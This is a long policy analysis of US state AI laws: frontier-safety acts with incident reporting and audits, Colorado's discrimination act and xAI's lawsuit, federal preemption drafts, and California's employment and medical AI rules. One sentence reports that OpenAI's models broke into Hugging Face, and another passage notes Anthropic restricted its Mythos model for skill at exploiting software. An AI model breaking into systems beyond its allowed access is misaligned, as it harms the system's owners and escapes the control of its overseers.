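The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes its definitions of a frontier model, a large frontier developer and catastrophic risk from California, and its 72-hour deadline, ownership statement and penalties from New York. It also repeats the narrow definition of a critical safety incident, so all three states have the same gap.

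Illinois follows California's whistleblower rules for safety staff. It also preserves other employees' right to report violations of the act under the state's general whistleblower law.

The table compares the three enacted laws with the bill that New York passed in June 2025.

| | New York, June 2025 | California SB 53 | New York, final | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 90 days after becoming law | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
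| Test for the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | No | No |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | No | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Attorney general and homeland security division | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
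| General power to write rules | No | No | Yes | No |
| Ownership statement and fees | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower section | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Local rules | Not addressed | Void on catastrophic risk if adopted since January 2025 | Not addressed | No local regulation of frontier models |
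| What an equivalent federal standard can replace | Nothing | Incident-reporting rules | Incident-reporting rules | The act, if the standard also requires audits |

### What an auditor would check

Starting in 2028, the Illinois act requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the act's section on frameworks and transparency. That section requires the developer to follow its own framework, so the auditor must compare what the company promised with what it did.

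Suppose a lab promises to test every new model for its ability to help someone build a biological weapon. If a model scores above 50 on the test, the lab will add filters, and its head of safety must approve the release. The auditor would ask for the test results, evidence that the filters worked, and the approval. If the lab released the model on March 1 but finished testing on March 10, the auditor would have to report the deviation if it was material, explain the lab's reasons, and recommend improvements. The auditor would also assess the lab's internal controls, including whether the executives responsible for safety have real authority.

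The auditor wouldn't have to decide whether 50 was a sensible threshold. If the lab had chosen 95 and the model scored 90, the lab could release it without filters and still pass. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could do everything in its framework and still release something risky. He wants outside evaluators to judge when models are ready for release.

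Vague promises are another problem. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, gives the example of a company that says it "may" ask outside experts for advice. An auditor can't catch the company breaking that promise, because the company keeps it whether or not it asks anyone.

Incident reporting falls under a different section of the act, so the audit covers it only indirectly. The framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the auditor can check whether the developer followed that process.

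The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. An auditor who wants to be hired again next year still has some reason to be lenient, as accountants do when they audit company finances. The developer must give the auditor unredacted versions of the documents it publishes under the act, but it can require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and take no notes.

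Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, which it also sends to the state. Even when state officials ask for the report, the developer may redact it to protect trade secrets or security. This still improves on SB 53, which requires no audits. Skipping the audit is a violation, and if an auditor finds that a developer did not follow its framework, the Illinois attorney general can use that finding as a starting point for a lawsuit.

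### Why the audit survived in Illinois

Trade groups objected mainly to the audit requirement. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), NetChoice asked Pritzker to veto the bill or at least strike the requirement, arguing that the necessary standards and certifying bodies "simply do not exist." CCIA (2026), which represents communications and technology firms, also saw practical problems. In a letter to Edly-Allen, the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) warned that there were too few qualified auditors and asked Illinois to wait for results from other states.

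They were right that nobody had settled how to audit a frontier developer. Under the act, auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices," which leaves a lot to work out in such a new field. But checking whether a company ran the tests it promised is much easier than certifying that a model is safe. Auditors and developers also had almost 18 months between the signing and the start of 2028 to prepare.

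The long preparation period can't explain why Illinois kept the audit when California dropped it, because California's draft had put off audits until 2030. The Hugging Face attack can't explain it either, because it became public after the Illinois votes.

OpenAI's position is a better explanation. It resisted SB 53 in 2025. According to Fortune (2026), in April 2026 it was backing a different Illinois bill, SB 3444, to exempt frontier developers from liability for certain disasters, including ones that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people. Anthropic opposed that bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card." OpenAI then endorsed SB 315, which Anthropic said it had been the first AI lab to support.

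OpenAI had a plausible commercial reason to change its mind. It preferred a federal law, but Congress hadn't passed one, and matching state laws were the next best option. OpenAI called this approach "reverse federalism," according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026). Illinois legislators estimated that California, New York and Illinois made up about 40% of the US AI market, enough to set a national standard in practice. California also already required OpenAI to follow a framework, so the audit was the main new requirement in the Illinois bill.

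Hochul bargained over New York's bill for months and got most of it rewritten. Pritzker signed all of Illinois's bill, even though NetChoice had offered him an easy way to remove only the audit requirement. His choice was easier because, although trade groups were telling him that audits were impossible, two of the handful of companies that would have to pay for them supported the bill.

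## How did the federal government treat the two kinds of law?

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to block almost every kind of state AI law, but the Senate refused. The Trump administration then focused on Colorado's discrimination law, criticizing it by name in an executive order and joining a lawsuit against it. By mid-2026, members of Congress from both parties wanted to copy much of the states' frontier-safety laws into federal law, though their plan would also stop states from writing their own.

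### The failed moratorium

In May 2025, the House passed President Trump's tax and spending bill by 215–214. One clause would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems." It would have blocked Colorado's act and the frontier-safety bills then before legislators in California and New York. Ordinary civil-rights law would mostly have remained enforceable, because the clause exempted general laws that treat AI like other technology.

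Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a condition on new federal broadband money. On July 1, senators voted 99–1 to remove it. Much of the opposition concerned other laws, such as those protecting children and musicians, so the vote isn't good evidence of what senators thought about discrimination or catastrophic risk. Republican leaders tried to attach a similar ban to the annual defense bill that autumn and failed again.

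### The December 2025 executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on December 11, 2025. In it, he argues that state AI laws subject companies to 50 different sets of rules, that some states regulate business outside their borders, and that some laws make companies build "ideological bias" into their models. The only example he names is Colorado's law, which he says might force companies to make their models give wrong answers to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups.

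That quotation omits the word "unlawful." Colorado's act defined algorithmic discrimination as *unlawful* differential treatment or impact. Without that word, the act seems to forbid any gap between groups.

Parts of the order could affect frontier-safety laws, although it doesn't mention catastrophic risk or name SB 53, which Governor Newsom had signed in September. It required the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days, including any that might force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. After that, the Federal Communications Commission was to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Frontier-safety laws consist mostly of disclosure and reporting requirements, so such a standard would probably weaken them more than it would weaken a law about hiring software.

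The executive order created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force can argue that a law burdens interstate commerce, conflicts with federal regulations or is otherwise illegal, but it has to persuade a judge, because an executive order can't repeal a state law.

The order also said that states on the Commerce Department's list would lose their "non-deployment" broadband funds, roughly what remains of a federal grant after a state has paid for its networks. It required other agencies to consider whether they could withhold discretionary grants unless a state agreed not to enforce its AI laws while receiving the money.

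This funding condition resembles the broadband condition that the Senate had just rejected. The order applies only as far as federal law allows, so a state that lost funds could argue that Congress never approved the condition. Virginia legislators were still citing the threat as a reason to postpone AI bills before the Commerce Department had listed any laws. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) reports that the department missed its March 11 deadline and hadn't published the list by April 29.

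Finally, the order directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs." The FTC published a proposed statement on July 1, 2026 (Moriarty, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, 2026). Under the proposal, a company may be deceiving customers if it steers its system toward an undisclosed goal, such as a political one, instead of what users asked for (Arnold & Porter, *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption*, 2026). A state law that required such steering would then conflict with the federal ban on deception.

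EPIC (2026) replied that obeying a consumer-protection law isn't deceptive. EFF (2026), a digital-rights group, argued that the FTC can't displace state laws that Congress has left alone. The deception theory also fits decision software badly, because the software's original output is a prediction rather than an established truth. A vendor that changes how its tool weighs old evictions replaces one prediction about a rental applicant, such as a score of 48, with another that may be more or less accurate.

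By July, Colorado had already repealed the provision that the FTC's theory mainly targeted, as Stateline points out. The theory hardly applies to SB 53. A developer may well stop its model from giving truthful answers about growing a dangerous virus, but SB 53 leaves that choice to the developer.

### xAI's four claims

On April 9, 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser in federal court to block the Colorado AI Act before it took effect on June 30. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) describes xAI's four claims.

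xAI's first claim was about free speech. It said the act would force it to retrain or constrain Grok to match the state's views on fairness, and that the disclosure rules would compel it to speak. Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* notes that the complaint cites a 2023 Supreme Court decision, *303 Creative v. Elenis*, which held that Colorado couldn't make a web designer create wedding sites for same-sex couples.

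But the act covered Grok only when somebody used it in a consequential decision, and a developer's duty of care extended only to uses the developer had intended and agreed to. Scoring a tenant also has little in common with designing a wedding website. The argument about disclosure is stronger, because a company's public statement about how it manages discrimination is speech. That argument could also matter most for SB 53, which requires developers to publish far more about themselves.

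The second claim was that the act unconstitutionally regulated business in other states. xAI is based in Palo Alto, California, and has no Colorado offices, yet the act could apply if its system affected a single Colorado resident. xAI also said the cost of retraining a model nationwide was "clearly excessive" compared with speculative local benefits.

The Supreme Court made this kind of claim harder to win in 2023, when it rejected a challenge to a California law on pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers raised most of the pigs in other states. If xAI won, the frontier-safety laws in New York and Illinois could be vulnerable too, because most of the companies they regulate develop their models in California.

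Third, xAI called the act too vague to obey, citing terms including "algorithmic discrimination," "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and "reasonable care." The act defined the first two at length, though a company could fairly say that the definitions left hard cases unresolved. The objection to "reasonable care" resembles the complaint about "unreasonable" risk in New York's June 2025 bill, since courts have little experience applying either standard to AI.

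The fourth claim was about equal protection, the constitutional rule that limits when a state may treat people differently based on race, sex and similar traits. xAI argued that the act's exemption for widening a pool of applicants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination" approved racial classifications without a good enough reason.

### The Justice Department joins

On April 24, the Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side, and the court agreed. It was the first time the department had intervened in a challenge to a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* credits the new task force with the intervention, but Cooper and colleagues note that the department's press release didn't mention the task force.

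The Justice Department (2026) described the act as an attempt to "infect" AI products with "woke DEI ideology." Its complaint was narrower than xAI's and relied only on equal protection because the department joined the case under the Civil Rights Act of 1964. That law lets it join private equal-protection lawsuits that it certifies are of "general public importance." Frontier-safety laws don't mention race or sex, so the department probably couldn't join a lawsuit against one this way, but it could still sue on other grounds.

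The department argued that the exemption for diversity authorized discrimination and that the duty to prevent disparate impact compelled it. A company that could be liable because of "statistics alone", it reasoned, would adjust its model until the gap between groups disappeared. Because jobs and college places are limited, raising one group's chances would lower another's, so the company would be discriminating on purpose to avoid an unintended gap.

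### Does preventing disparate impact compel discrimination?

Equal protection restricts states, not private companies, so the department had to show that Colorado's law would force companies to discriminate. The best reply is that a company could comply without treating anyone differently by race.

Suppose the tenant-scoring tool that rejected Dana deducts 20 points for any eviction case, including cases the tenant won. Of 100 white applicants, 10 lose points only because of a case they won, compared with 25 of 100 Black applicants. The vendor finds that cases tenants won don't predict missed rent and removes them from the score. This raises the scores of those 10 white applicants and 25 Black applicants, which narrows the gap while applying the same rule to everyone. Some other applicants will now lose an apartment to a person who moved ahead of them, but they lose it because the tool predicts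 missed rent more accurately.

The vendor could also have narrowed the gap by adding five points to every Black applicant's score. That would treat applicants differently by race, and the department would have a strong case against a law that required it. Colorado's act required reasonable care, not score adjustments or equal results, and it counted only unlawful impact as discrimination. Under ordinary disparate-impact law, a company can usually defend a practice it can show is justified, so "statistics alone" describes the act poorly.

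Each side can find some support in the Supreme Court's decisions. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Court ruled against New Haven, which had thrown out a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates did much better than Black candidates. The department can fairly cite the case as a warning about correcting results by race. But the Court also said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance. Colorado's impact assessments were meant to make deployers do something similar with software.

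In *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims but warned that without proper limits they could push defendants toward racial quotas. The department's argument is most convincing on this point. A landlord that faces penalties of up to $20,000 per affected applicant, and doesn't know what a court will consider reasonable, might decide that equal numbers across racial groups are the safest choice. Adjusting scores by race is also cheaper than finding out why a model produces a gap. The act didn't tell companies to do this, but its vagueness could have encouraged some of them.

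That is a reason to write clearer rules, such as a ban on companies adjusting scores by race, but not a good reason to strike down every duty to look for disparate impact. The act had never taken effect, so the department couldn't name a company that Colorado had forced to discriminate.

Its argument about the diversity exemption is probably stronger, because the act treated some efforts to help particular groups more leniently. Colorado could answer that widening a pool of applicants, say by advertising apartments in more neighborhoods, doesn't decide who gets an apartment, and that federal civil-rights law would still apply. But a court that disagreed could strike down only the exemption, so this argument put much less of the law at risk.

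No court has ruled on either argument.

### A law that Colorado can't enforce yet

Weiser didn't oppose the request to suspend the act. On the day the Justice Department moved to intervene, he joined xAI and the department in asking the court to pause the case because legislators might replace the act. In the motion, which StateScoop quotes, Weiser said he didn't intend to enforce the act or any replacement until he had finished writing rules.

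The magistrate judge granted the request on April 27 in *Minute Order* (Chung, 2026). The order gives xAI 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules to ask for a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement while the case continues. Weiser may not start an investigation or enforcement action over any violation that happens up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request. The order covers both the original act and its replacement, and its wording isn't limited to violations by xAI.

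Suppose Colorado adopts its rules on December 15, 2026, xAI files on January 12, and the court rules on March 31. The new act's duties begin on January 1, but under the order, Weiser's office could never pursue a violation that happened before April 15. If Dana's landlord rejected her in February without sending the required explanation, the office couldn't act on it even after April 15, and Dana couldn't sue under the act either.

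On May 14, Colorado replaced the act, removing the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. National Law Review concludes that this made many of xAI's claims moot, leaving the court nothing to decide on them. The change weakened the Justice Department's case most, because that case challenged the duty to prevent disparate impact and an exemption from the definition of discrimination. xAI could still amend its complaint to challenge the new disclosure rules as compelled speech, or phrases like "materially influence" as vague.

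The case was still pending in early October, and enforcement was suspended (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). If the state meets its January 1 deadline for final rules, xAI will have to file by late January.

### Frontier laws in the courts

SB 53 had been in force for almost four months when the Justice Department joined the Colorado case. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) calls this the administration's first move in court against state AI regulation. The administration therefore chose a discrimination law that had never taken effect as its first target, even though companies were already obeying a frontier-safety law. This comparison covers only the period up to April, before Illinois passed SB 315 and while New York's RAISE Act was still months from taking effect.

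xAI had gone to court over a California law in December 2025, but it challenged AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. A district judge refused to block AB 2013, and xAI appealed. The case is still relevant to SB 53, because both laws make developers publish information they might prefer to keep private. If xAI eventually wins on free-speech grounds, a developer could try a similar argument against having to publish a frontier AI framework.

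The Justice Department has also opposed a state AI law that doesn't deal with discrimination. In August 2026 it supported xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On September 4 the court refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue. The court didn't discuss whether xAI was likely to win. xAI appealed the same day, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

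### Mythos and the shift on frontier risk

In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organizations access to its new Mythos model because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Around the start of June, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, with a focus on cybersecurity, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Six months earlier, his order on state laws had described regulation mainly as an obstacle to winning the AI race.

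Mythos probably contributed to the change. Its own developer considered it too dangerous for general release, and the federal reviews dealt with the same danger. The timing alone isn't enough to establish how much Mythos mattered. The change was modest, since companies could decline to take part.

The administration still opposed Colorado. It joined xAI's lawsuit in the same month that Anthropic restricted Mythos, and the FTC followed with its proposal in July.

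### How Congress might replace the state laws

On March 20, 2026, the White House recommended that Congress adopt a single national approach and limit states' power to impose their own rules on AI developers, according to ChatAI's *xAI vs. Colorado*. Depending on its wording, such a limit could damage frontier-safety laws more than discrimination laws. SB 53 regulates only developers, whereas Colorado's act also regulates landlords and employers that use AI.

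The same problem arises in the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on June 4. For three years, it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but leave alone state laws on how people use or deploy AI, along with general civil-rights law.

The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Roll Call notes that the draft doesn't distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, argues that all three laws necessarily regulate development, because only developers have the information the laws require. On that reading, states would lose these laws for at least three years and get a federal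 version instead.

The federal version would be stronger than the three state laws. Large frontier developers would have to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents to federal and state regulators, and accept outside audits. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards, which none of the state laws does. Penalties would reach $1 million per day.

Developers would also have to hire federally licensed organizations to judge whether they had reduced catastrophic risks to an acceptable level. Unlike auditors in Illinois, these reviewers could object that a lab had set its own danger threshold too high. State attorneys general would also be able to enforce the federal rules.

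Obernolte and Trahan argue that risks from AI "don't stop at state lines," while acknowledging that many of the states' efforts "reflect serious work" (Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*). Brad Carson, ARI's president, objects that the draft bill would turn today's minimum into a maximum. His worry is reasonable. States learned how narrow their definition of a critical safety incident was only when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, a month after the draft appeared. Under the draft, California might have had to wait for the Commerce Department or Congress to fix the definition. The three-year limit reduces this problem, but AI can change a lot in that time.

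The draft would mostly leave discrimination law to the states. Dana's landlord would still have to tell her about the tenant score and offer a human review where practical. The vendor would probably still have to give the landlord documents, because the draft preserves rules about distributing and offering AI systems. But a state law requiring vendors to test their models for disparate impact during training might count as regulating "development," which the draft forbids states to do. Trahan's summary lists no federal duty that would replace such a requirement.

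By September, Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different bill, according to a Reuters report cited in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in court. This is close to what Newsom vetoed in SB 1047 and Governor Hochul removed from the RAISE Act.

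The Senate bill would also override state AI laws, but it's unclear which ones because the negotiators hadn't published a text. If it overrides only laws on catastrophic risk, states would lose their disclosure rules and the federal government would gain the power to stop dangerous releases. If it also overrides laws on automated decisions, Dana could lose her right to an explanation and gain protection only against a very different danger.

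## What happened in states that considered both kinds of law?

In both 2024 and 2025, California's legislature passed a frontier-safety bill and set aside a broad bill on algorithmic discrimination. The same legislators, governor and lobbyists dealt with both bills, so the difference can't come from California being friendlier to regulation than Virginia or Texas. Illinois, Connecticut and New York allow similar comparisons. All four states adopted some rules on automated decisions, but these were usually narrower than Colorado's original act or adopted in a different way.

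### California's broad bill

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote California's broad algorithmic-discrimination bills. Her 2024 bill, AB 2930, resembled the Colorado AI Act. It would have required companies to assess the tools they used in consequential decisions for discrimination and to tell people when they used such tools. Senate amendments that August limited the bill to employment, and Bauer-Kahan gave up on a final vote on August 31, the last night of the session. The legislature had passed SB 1047 a few days earlier.

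She tried again in 2025 with AB 1018. The advocacy group TechEquity Action and the state branch of the Service Employees International Union sponsored the bill, which the Assembly passed 50–16 on June 2, according to a floor analysis by the California Legislature (2025). According to the successive summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1018* (2026), the bill at first required developers to evaluate how their systems performed and give deployers the results. Deployers would have to tell people about the system, let them opt out of it or appeal its decision, and submit the system to outside audits. The attorney general could demand an unredacted copy of any "disparate impact assessment" within 30 days.

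On September 5, 2025, senators exempted generative AI from the bill and shortened how long companies had to keep documents. But a week later Bauer-Kahan paused the bill until 2026 to allow more time for talks with Governor Newsom and more than 70 opponents, according to CalMatters (2025). Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) reports that the industry's concerns helped stop it.

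The Senate moved the bill to its inactive file on September 13, the day it gave SB 53 final approval. According to FastDemocracy, Senator Wiener, who wrote SB 53, requested the move. An Assembly bill needs a senator to manage it on the Senate floor, so we probably can't infer Wiener's own view of the bill from his request.

AB 1018 came back in a much weaker form on August 21, 2026, ten days before the session ended. *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026), by OCBC, an Orange County business council that opposed the bill, lists the changes. The new version no longer required impact assessments or outside audits, and developers mainly had to give deployers instructions and technical information. Most of a deployer's duties applied only after an "adverse outcome," such as a rejection or a much worse price, and deployers had 30 days instead of five to send certain notices.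 The bill no longer covered several uses in education, and it gave special treatment to companies under federal health-privacy law.

This is close to the act Colorado had passed in May. After rejecting Dana, a California landlord would have had to tell her about the tenant score and let her appeal, but would not have had to check the score for racial bias.

OCBC called the amendments "meaningful improvements" but still opposed the bill, objecting to another set of state duties and the prospect of lawsuits by public officials. The Senate amended the bill again on August 28 and had it ready for a vote on August 30. The session ended the next day, and the bill's history shows no vote. *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026) doesn't list it among the main AI bills that passed. Because the two-year session is over, Bauer-Kahan or another legislator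 would have to introduce a new bill.

AB 1018 suggests that excessive paperwork wasn't the only reason the discrimination bills failed. By the end, it required little more than Colorado's replacement act, which passed easily. The difference may be that if negotiations failed in Colorado, businesses would face the 2024 act, which was worse for them and about to take effect. California's opponents could defeat AB 1018 without ending up worse off.

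### The ban on "robo bosses"

Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 7, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, got further. It would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire people, and required them to notify employees and job applicants in writing when they used such software in employment decisions. The legislature passed it in September 2025. Newsom vetoed it on October 13, two weeks after he signed SB 53.

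In his veto message, Newsom shared McNerney's concern that these systems could harm workers, but he found the bill's restrictions "overly broad," according to Ogletree Deakins. The trade publication HR Dive quotes his complaint about "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that use "even the most innocuous tools." He also thought the bill failed to address misuse directly. He noted that the state privacy agency's coming regulations already "partially covered" some of these uses, according to Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025). The legislature did not override the veto before its time to do so ran out in March 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB7* (2025).

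Sen. McNerney then introduced another bill, SB 947. The Assembly passed it 53–14 and the Senate 28–10, according to his office. Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027.

Suppose a warehouse uses software that scores workers on their speed and recommends firing the slowest. Under SB 947, the warehouse can't fire someone on the score alone. If it relies primarily on the score, a person must corroborate it, such as by checking whether the worker was slow because a conveyor belt had broken. The warehouse must then give the worker a written notice along with the decision and, if she asks, describe the data about her that the software used. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) states that no other state bans sole reliance on software for these decisions.

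The law also forbids employers to punish workers because software predicts they will exercise their legal rights. A warehouse couldn't, for example, score employees on how likely they are to join a union and then cut the shifts of those with high scores.

Legislators weakened SB 947 before passing it, as the summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show. Early versions let workers sue for damages and get a copy of the last 12 months of data the software had used. The final law gives them only a description of the data and leaves enforcement to the state Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. Legislators also replaced "worker" with "employee" and deleted "deactivation," the usual word for removing a driver from an app, so the law probably doesn't help most gig workers. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. A warehouse that fired 40 people in violation of the law might owe $20,000 in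 penalties, although a court could also order other relief.

SB 947 addresses one of Newsom's objections to SB 7. Instead of telling every applicant and employee that it uses some piece of software, an employer has to notify only the people it has disciplined or fired mainly because of the software. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce complained in 2026 that the new bill had "overly broad definitions or undefined standards." Newsom had made nearly the same objection to SB 7, but he signed SB 947.

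Politics probably contributed to Newsom's change of mind, which the narrower text made easier. He is likely to run for president, and union leaders had told him that his decisions on nine AI bills would affect their support, according to Johnson (2026) in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*. He signed seven of the nine bills.

SB 947 is more a labor law than a discrimination law. It doesn't cover hiring, and it doesn't require an employer to compare how often the software recommends firing Black and white workers. If the warehouse's scores are biased but accurately record each worker's speed, a manager might corroborate them all.

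### A duty of care for medical software

On the same day, Newsom signed SB 503, which comes closer to Colorado's original idea. It concerns AI that helps doctors with diagnosis and treatment. According to Tobey and colleagues, developers must make reasonable efforts to find and reduce "reasonably foreseeable" risks that their systems have biased impacts. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes this as a duty to take reasonable steps against "known or predictable bias."

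California's duty to look for bias in advance applied to one kind of product. Colorado's 2024 act imposed almost the same duty on developers in every field it covered, and Colorado repealed the act. The hospital setting may have helped in California, because a diagnostic tool that works worse for some patients is plainly faulty, and health-care companies are used to testing for faults. Landlords and lenders have no similar tradition. A state can still enact such a duty if it covers a narrow enough field.

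### Regulations instead of statutes

California's most general rules on automated decisions came from state agencies, not from any of these bills. The agencies had finished two sets of AI regulations by the time Newsom vetoed SB 7, according to National Law Review. Neither set needed a vote in the legislature or the governor's signature, because the agencies were using powers they already had.

The first set comes from the Civil Rights Council, which writes rules under California's main employment-discrimination law, the Fair Employment and Housing Act. Its regulations took effect on October 1, 2025. They confirm that an employer violates the act if it uses an automated system that discriminates, including through disparate impact. Employers must keep the system's data for four years. A vendor that screens applicants on an employer's behalf may count as the employer's agent.

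The regulations don't require employers to test their software for bias, but either side in a lawsuit can use evidence about whether the employer tested, how well and how recently, what it found and how it responded. In California, unlike under the Texas act, a rejected applicant can start a claim with selection rates like those of the earlier hiring tool. An employer that never tested will have to explain why, though it could still defend the tool as job-related.

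The four-year rule requires the employer to have kept the records needed to calculate those rates, so her lawyer can ask for them too.

The second set comes from the California Privacy Protection Agency, which voters told to write rules on automated decisions when they passed Proposition 24, a privacy ballot measure, in 2020. Businesses that already use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions, including those about jobs, housing, lending, education and health care, must comply from January 1, 2027, the day Colorado's new duties begin.

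A business must tell people before it uses the technology, explain on request how the system reached its result, and let them opt out. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a person with authority to overturn the decision. It must also write a risk assessment, which can cover harms such as unlawful discrimination.

Under a further exception for hiring, an employer needn't offer an opt-out if it uses the tool only to judge how well applicants would do the job, and if the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. An employer that wants to use this exception has a good reason to test its tool, because otherwise it can't know whether it qualifies.

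The rules have two large gaps. They apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so they wouldn't cover the tool if a leasing manager understood Dana's score, considered other information and had the power to ignore the score. They also exclude many small landlords, because they bind only businesses that California's privacy law covers, mainly those with revenue above about $26.6 million or with data on at least 100,000 people or households.

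Newsom had some influence even without signing anything. In April 2025 he wrote to the privacy agency urging it not to go too far, and its board then narrowed its draft. Earlier versions would have covered more technology, including some that only assisted a human decision-maker.

Newsom cited the regulations as one reason to veto SB 7, and OCBC cited the growing number of existing rules in opposing AB 1018. But the privacy rules are only a partial protection, since they give a worker notice and a way to object but don't stop an employer from firing her on software's advice alone. Legislators had to pass SB 947 to prevent that. An agency can act when a legislature won't, but its rules may make later legislation less likely.

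### Illinois and the Human Rights Act

Illinois shows more clearly than California that a strict rule can pass. Governor Pritzker signed HB 3773 in August 2024, less than three months after Governor Polis signed the Colorado AI Act with reservations. The Illinois law took effect on schedule in January 2026.

HB 3773 amends the Illinois Human Rights Act, the state's general discrimination law, to add three rules for employers. An employer may not use AI that "has the effect" of discriminating against employees based on a protected trait in recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline, firing and similar decisions. It may not use zip codes as a proxy for a protected trait. And it must tell people when it uses AI for these decisions.

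The words "has the effect" matter most because they remove the need to prove intent, so using the hiring tool described earlier could violate this law. The text refers to effects on "employees" even though it covers recruitment and hiring, and an employer's lawyer might try to exploit that inconsistency. The zip-code rule addresses one of the most common causes of unintended bias, since American neighborhoods are still segregated enough that an address often reveals an applicant's race.

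In some ways HB 3773 is tougher than the act Colorado repealed. It applies even to very small employers. An applicant can file a charge with the state's Department of Human Rights and eventually go to court, whereas only Colorado's attorney general could enforce the 2024 act. An Illinois employer can't gain a legal presumption in its favor by completing an impact assessment.

HB 3773 requires employers to do very little in advance, with no paperwork apart from the notice. It places no duties on vendors, and it applies to banks, landlords and insurers only in how they treat their own staff. In 2024, Illinois legislators also considered a bill closer to Colorado's, HB 5116, which would have required yearly impact assessments of automated decision tools, but it did not pass.

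Employers also had less to object to because the Human Rights Act already banned job discrimination, whether or not software was involved. A skeptic could call HB 3773 a clarification, as Fisher Phillips did with the Texas act, but the two states clarified different things. Texas wrote a separate rule for AI that covers only intentional discrimination, while Illinois made clear that an employer can't escape liability for a discriminatory result because software produced it.

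HB 3773 has also attracted less federal hostility than Colorado's act, although the Justice Department's argument in the xAI case would apply at least as well to a law under which liability depends on effects. Illinois employers had been subject to HB 3773 for almost four months when the department joined that case. The law may have escaped notice because it is short and part of an old civil-rights law, but the department could still turn its attention to it at any time.

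Two years later Pritzker signed SB 315, the frontier-safety law with annual audits. Illinois passed a version of each kind of law and rejected the discrimination bill that most resembled Colorado's, so it had no general preference for one kind over the other.

### Connecticut's third attempt

Connecticut did not pass the template in 2024 or 2025, although James Maroney, who started the multistate working group, is a senator there. His SB 2 passed the state Senate 24–12 in April 2024. Governor Ned Lamont, a fellow Democrat, doubted that each state should write its own AI rules and threatened a veto, and the House never voted. In 2025 the Senate passed a new SB 2 by 32–4, but Lamont still opposed it and the House again declined to take it up.

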